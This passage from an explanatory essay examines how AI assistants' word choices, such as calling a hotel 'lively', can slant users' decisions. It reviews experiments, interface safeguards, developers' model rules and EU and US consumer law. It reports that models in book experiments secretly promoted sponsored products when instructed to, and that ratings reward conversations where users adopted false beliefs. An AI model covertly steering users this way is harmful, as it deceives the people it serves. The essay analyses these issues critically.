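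A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, is relevant to the endorsement test. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got better ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users showed signs of distorted values or actions, partly because researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret. Approval therefore seems least informative when people don't know they have been affected. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say whether Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

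Training assistants on such ratings could reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. One Claude model drafted 3,600 conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. They then had another Claude model produce 32 answers to each and checked which ones a standard preference model favoured. Choosing answers by its scores did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so the model had not learned to favour or reject answers that encourage people to hand over their judgment. On Klenk's account, failing to discourage such answers is a fault in itself if the people who train the assistant know about it and do nothing.

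## Safeguards and how well they work

A safeguard against slanted wording can change what the traveller sees on the screen, what the model writes, or what a company is allowed to tell it to write. The most familiar safeguard, a "Sponsored" label, made little detectable difference to people's choices in the book experiments. Some other changes to the screen have better evidence, but researchers have mostly tested them on tasks such as pricing houses and sorting news, not on words like "lively".

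### Both wordings, and a figure beside the adjective

An assistant can give both frames at once, as in "80% of guests slept well and 20% did not", which adds a few words for the traveller to read. This works very well on language models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, once the prompt stated both probabilities, the models' advice varied about as much as chance alone would produce. It works less well on people, who still gave fairly favourable ratings after reading both frames in Leong and colleagues' experiment.

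Evaluative descriptors are harder to pair fairly. If one guest in 20 complains about the street, calling it "lively or noisy, depending on whom you ask" gives the minority view equal weight. "Lively, according to 38 of the 40 guests who mentioned the street" keeps the proportion, if the count is correct.

Another option is to keep the adjective and add a measurement, such as "lively, 62 decibels at night". Nobody seems to have tested this on hotel descriptions, but Levin and Gaeth's averaging model suggests that the measurement would reduce the adjective's effect. Suppose a traveller rates "lively" 7 and "noisy" 4, and rates the decibel figure 5 whichever word it accompanies. If she weights the word and the figure equally, her overall ratings are 6 and 4.5, so the gap between the two wordings shrinks from 3 points to 1.5.

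If she doesn't know what 62 decibels sounds like, she will give the figure little weight and the gap will hardly shrink. The decibel scale is also unhelpful to most people, since an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. Comparing the noise with that of a typical hotel in the city would help more than the number alone, because it would give readers the standard they otherwise infer from the wording, as knowledge of the league did for basketball fans.

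Measurements can be slanted too. A company could publish decibel figures only for its rivals' hotels, or measure the streets outside its partners' hotels on a quiet Tuesday in February. The figures protect travellers only if every hotel has one and all are measured the same way.

### Reviews before the summary

Putting the guest reviews above the AI summary means people see the reviews first. Wang and colleagues' Amazon experiment is good evidence that this helps, because summaries had much less influence when people had already read the reviews.

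If a review takes 20 seconds to read, reading four reviews for each of ten hotels takes more than 13 minutes, and the summary was meant to spare people that effort. A traveller on her phone can also scroll past the reviews. Unless the site draws the reviews at random, choosing which ones to show is emphasis framing again.

A quicker version would link the word to its evidence, so that tapping "lively" opens the reviews behind it. This takes no time unless the traveller uses it, but it protects only people suspicious enough to tap.

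### The traveller's own judgment first

An assistant can ask for the user's judgment before it gives its own. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which this made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. However, radiologists who judged X-rays first also made less use of the AI's advice when it was more accurate than they were. Related designs make people wait 30 seconds for the advice or request it. According to the review, such designs slow decisions and reduce people's trust in the system.

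Some later experiments can't show how much answering alone first helps, because they required it of everyone. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had all participants answer each question alone before getting any help from the AI. So did *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared six kinds of decision support in an experiment with 108 people on planning meals for diabetes. With 18 people for each kind, it could reliably detect only very large differences between them (a *d* of about 0.9, by the rule of thumb given earlier).

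Travel raises a further problem because a traveller has no opinion of a hotel she has never heard of, but she can say what matters to her before she reads anything. If she gives quiet a weight of 0.4 and then books the room above the bars, the assistant can remind her of her answer and ask whether she has changed her mind. Of all the changes to the screen, this one most directly addresses shifts in how much weight she gives each quality, which facts about the street don't correct.

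A form that asks travellers to weight their priorities can itself influence their judgments. Experiments on intermediate judgments suggest that making one judgment can change later ones, and a traveller may stick to her first answer merely to be consistent. The form's wording also matters, since "How important is a peaceful night?" and "How much do you mind a bit of street life?" would probably produce different weights.

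### Evidence without a recommendation

Many AI advisers give an answer and then justify it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called *evaluative AI*, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the conclusion to the user.

Le and colleagues tested this with 302 people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

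| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence on every option agreed with wrong predictions much less often, and took no more time. They also did slightly better on a combined measure of accuracy and confidence. Showing the evidence for a prediction but hiding the prediction itself was a poor compromise, apparently because people couldn't tell which price the evidence supported and relied on their own ideas about houses.

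The benefit depends on how good the AI is. Compared with showing the prediction, the evaluative display cut agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right ones by 6.6. If p is the share of cases in which the model is right, hiding its prediction pays only when

(1 − p) × 20.6 > p × 6.6

This holds when p is below about 76%. The true limit may be lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still pick another wrong one. The calculation also assumes people would react the same way to a better model, which they might not.

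In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, 140 people sorted news items into business, entertainment and politics with help from an AI whose stated accuracy was either 90% or 65%. With the 90% system, people did best when it just recommended a category. With the 65% system, they tended to do best when it laid out evidence for and against each category, though this advantage was statistically significant only over a third design, the devil's advocate.

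### Time, thresholds and misleading evidence

Benk and Miller's 2026 word-puzzle experiment had less encouraging results on time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation, and were no more accurate overall. The two experiments' results may differ because Le and colleagues' recommendation group also had evidence to read, while Benk and Miller's had only the recommendation. For a traveller comparing ten hotels, an extra 20 seconds per hotel would add up to a little over three minutes.

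People who saw recommendations, with or without an explanation, needed less evidence to say "yes" in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Those who took the time to explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no such drift, and improved most at telling real themes from false ones. Adding the exploration tools to a recommendation did not remove the recommendation's effect. If an assistant writes "lively, and our top pick" above a balanced list of pros and cons, the pick may therefore keep most of its influence.

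The list can also mislead. For one of the houses in Le and colleagues' study, the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant chose medium, although the right answer was high. Their method does suggest a way to keep empty adjectives out of such lists. It scores each piece of evidence by

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the option is true) / P(evidence if it is not)]

Earlier, guests called 80% of pleasant streets and 30% of unpleasant ones "lively", so the word has a weight of ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98, in favour of a pleasant street. If an assistant used the word for 80% of both, the weight would be ln(1), or 0, and the word would drop off the list. But the company would need an audit to find out how its assistant uses the word.

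### A devil's advocate

Ma and colleagues' devil's advocate always argued against the participant's first answer, even when the AI agreed with it. This made people less likely to end up with a wrong answer when the AI was also wrong, but more likely to abandon or miss a right one. People didn't want to keep using it, whether the AI was more or less accurate. With the more accurate AI, they found it more mentally demanding than the version that laid out evidence on each category.

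When the AI was weak, participants felt most autonomous using that version. The finding is welcome but modest, because how free people feel is a poor guide to how much the AI influences them, and this "analyzer" also highlighted the two categories that the AI rated most likely. The experiment had just over 20 people in each of its six groups, and Ma and colleagues call their sample small.

In the hotel case, an assistant playing devil's advocate would help a light sleeper who was drawn to a hotel by the word "lively". It would hurt one who had already picked the quieter hotel, because it would list that hotel's drawbacks. In the book experiments, such one-sided caveats were among the strategies most closely associated with sponsored choices. A company that earns commissions could use them to sell while presenting them as help with critical thinking.

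### Developers' written rules

Rules for how a model writes apply before the user sees the text, and they add no reading time. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits models from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda. Its examples of steering include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Where an objective stance is appropriate, the model should "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". The factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrased the question.

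These rules support describing the hotel as "lively, according to most guests", which cites a source, but they don't clearly forbid a bare "lively". The rule on subjective terms applies particularly to sensitive or controversial topics, and a street with bars isn't really one. The model also has to distinguish the factual parts of its answer from the rest. The bars' closing time is a fact, so it should be the same for a traveller who asks for "somewhere fun" and one who asks for "somewhere I can sleep", though whether the hotel is a good choice may reasonably differ between them.

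The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is stricter about framing. It tells Claude not to create false impressions on purpose, even through technically true statements or selective framing. It also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. As a test, it suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that wrote "lively" to earn a commission from a poor sleeper would fail this test, but one that wrote it out of a habit of cheerful wording would pass because it would have no hidden motive to disclose.

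The rules in both documents therefore do not cover a slant that a model picked up in training, because such a slant involves no agenda and, on most views, no intention. OpenAI's rule on steering concerns the model's own agenda, and its rule on omissions covers information the model withholds deliberately. Anthropic's rule on framing concerns false impressions that Claude creates intentionally.

### What a business can still ask for

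A company that builds a travel assistant on another company's model has considerable freedom to use it to promote its own products. The Model Spec forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers, but not for the business deploying it. In one of its examples, the model is supposed to comply when a fictional shop called Acme tells it not to bring up other shops and to steer customers who ask about them towards Acme's products. Acme also tells the model not to disparage competitors, but that rule is Acme's own, and another shop might leave it out.

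According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override. This prevents a model from drifting away from them because of a hint in the conversation, but a system prompt such as "promote our partner hotels" is explicit and can override them.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some kinds of deception, and in the Model Spec the company commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover a travel company's app built on OpenAI's models, where the model or OpenAI's enforcement staff would have to decide when promotion has become manipulation.

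Anthropic's constitution lets businesses restrict Claude to certain tasks or products, but not turn it against the users it is talking to. A business could presumably have Claude recommend only partner hotels, but not invent a shortage of rooms. Claude has to judge cases in between, such as calling the partner hotel "lively" and another "quiet, but far from everything."

How closely models follow such rules is also uncertain. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can produce unintended behaviour. On OpenAI's own test, the later GPT-5 models shown score in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. The score averages results over prompts covering every text-related part of the Model Spec, so it doesn't show how often hotel descriptions break the rule on subjective terms. In the book experiments, models from both companies secretly promoted sponsored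 books when instructed to, although the prompt included a statement that participants had consented.

Outsiders can check as well. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the written rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, ran them on 16 models, and had language models judge the answers. It found places where a rule's wording may not match what its writers meant. Publishing the rules makes such audits possible, which may be a larger benefit than any single sentence in them.

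### European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and bans some manipulative AI systems outright. A system falls under the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
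- People consequently take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A hidden instruction to push the busy hotel might meet the first three conditions. The word "lively" isn't subliminal, since the traveller can read it, but concealing the commission could well count as deceptive. The instruction would fail the fourth condition, though, because a bad night's sleep is not significant harm. Also, under recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

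Unintended slant is even less likely to meet the ban's conditions. The word "purposefully" seems to exclude it, though not completely. Recital 29 doesn't require an intention to cause harm, and the European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines on the ban that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The harm would still have to be significant, so the ban is more likely to matter for an assistant that persuades people to take out ruinous loans than for one that describes hotels too favorably.

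The Digital Services Act has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it covers only platforms that publish content for their users, such as a booking site with guest reviews, so a separate chat assistant may fall outside it. It is also unclear whether the adjectives in a summary count as part of an interface's design, as the size of a button does.

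Article 25 also does not apply where an older law already covers the practice. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers most dealings between businesses and consumers, and it is fairly well suited to slanted wording. Under its Article 6, a practice can be misleading even if the information is factually correct, when the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. Its blacklist, as amended in 2019, also bans search results that hide paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A regulator could use these rules against a travel assistant that conceals its commissions. It would find it harder to act against a single favourable adjective, because it would have to show that the word was likely to mislead the average traveller.

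The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design and unfair personalisation, among other things. The Commission's work programme for 2026 scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter, and the European Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, so the Act can't protect anyone from an assistant's wording in 2026.

### American law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. The commission's Endorsement Guides add that people who endorse a product should disclose any payment or other connection that their audience wouldn't expect. In 2023, its staff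 applied the same idea to AI in a post for businesses, saying that people should know when an AI product steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. Such posts are non-binding advice.

A company thus takes a legal risk when it hides a commission, but usually not when it chooses a flattering descriptor. American law tolerates *puffery*, vague praise that no reasonable buyer would take as a statement of fact, and "lively" or "unforgettable" would often qualify. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that readers draw inferences from such words. Since labels had so little effect in the book experiments, a travel company that clearly discloses its commissions may satisfy the law without changing many customers' bookings.

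### Slant that nobody intended

Many of these safeguards assume that somebody is trying to influence the traveller. They help much less when training has made a model too warm or too harsh.

| Safeguard | Effect on unintended slant |
|---|---|
| Both wordings | Reduces it for the attributes covered, but not for those left out |
| Measured facts | Let the reader correct it, if she can interpret them |
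| Reviews before the summary | Let her correct it, if she reads them |
| Her priorities first | Can reveal a change in her weights, but not its cause |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Removes a slanted verdict, but not slanted evidence |
| Devil's advocate | Offsets it only when it happens to favour her first choice |
| "Sponsored" label | None, because there is no sponsor |
| Developers' rules | Little, unless the developer also tests for it |
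| AI Act ban | Very little |
| Consumer law | Possible, since intent isn't required, but somebody has to find the slant |
| Audits of the text | Find it on average, but not in a single description |

The changes to the screen work better here than labels or the AI Act because they don't depend on anyone's motive. A decibel figure helps the traveller whether the word "lively" was chosen carelessly or because someone paid for it. But these changes don't reveal the slant, and the traveller can't detect it herself because she usually sees only one description of each hotel. Detecting it takes someone who compares thousands of descriptions, such as the developer, a regulator or an outside auditor.

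Combining audits with facts is probably the most practical safeguard. If an audit finds that summaries of poorly rated hotels are too favourable, the developer can change the instructions or the training and then measure again. A traveller who needs her sleep can check the decibel figure and the closing time of the bars. Neither measure gives her much more to read, which matters because people tend to skip safeguards that take effort. However, neither helps much if the assistant has gradually led her to care less about sleep. The only listed safeguard that might help with that is a record of what she said she wanted before the assistant began describing hotels.
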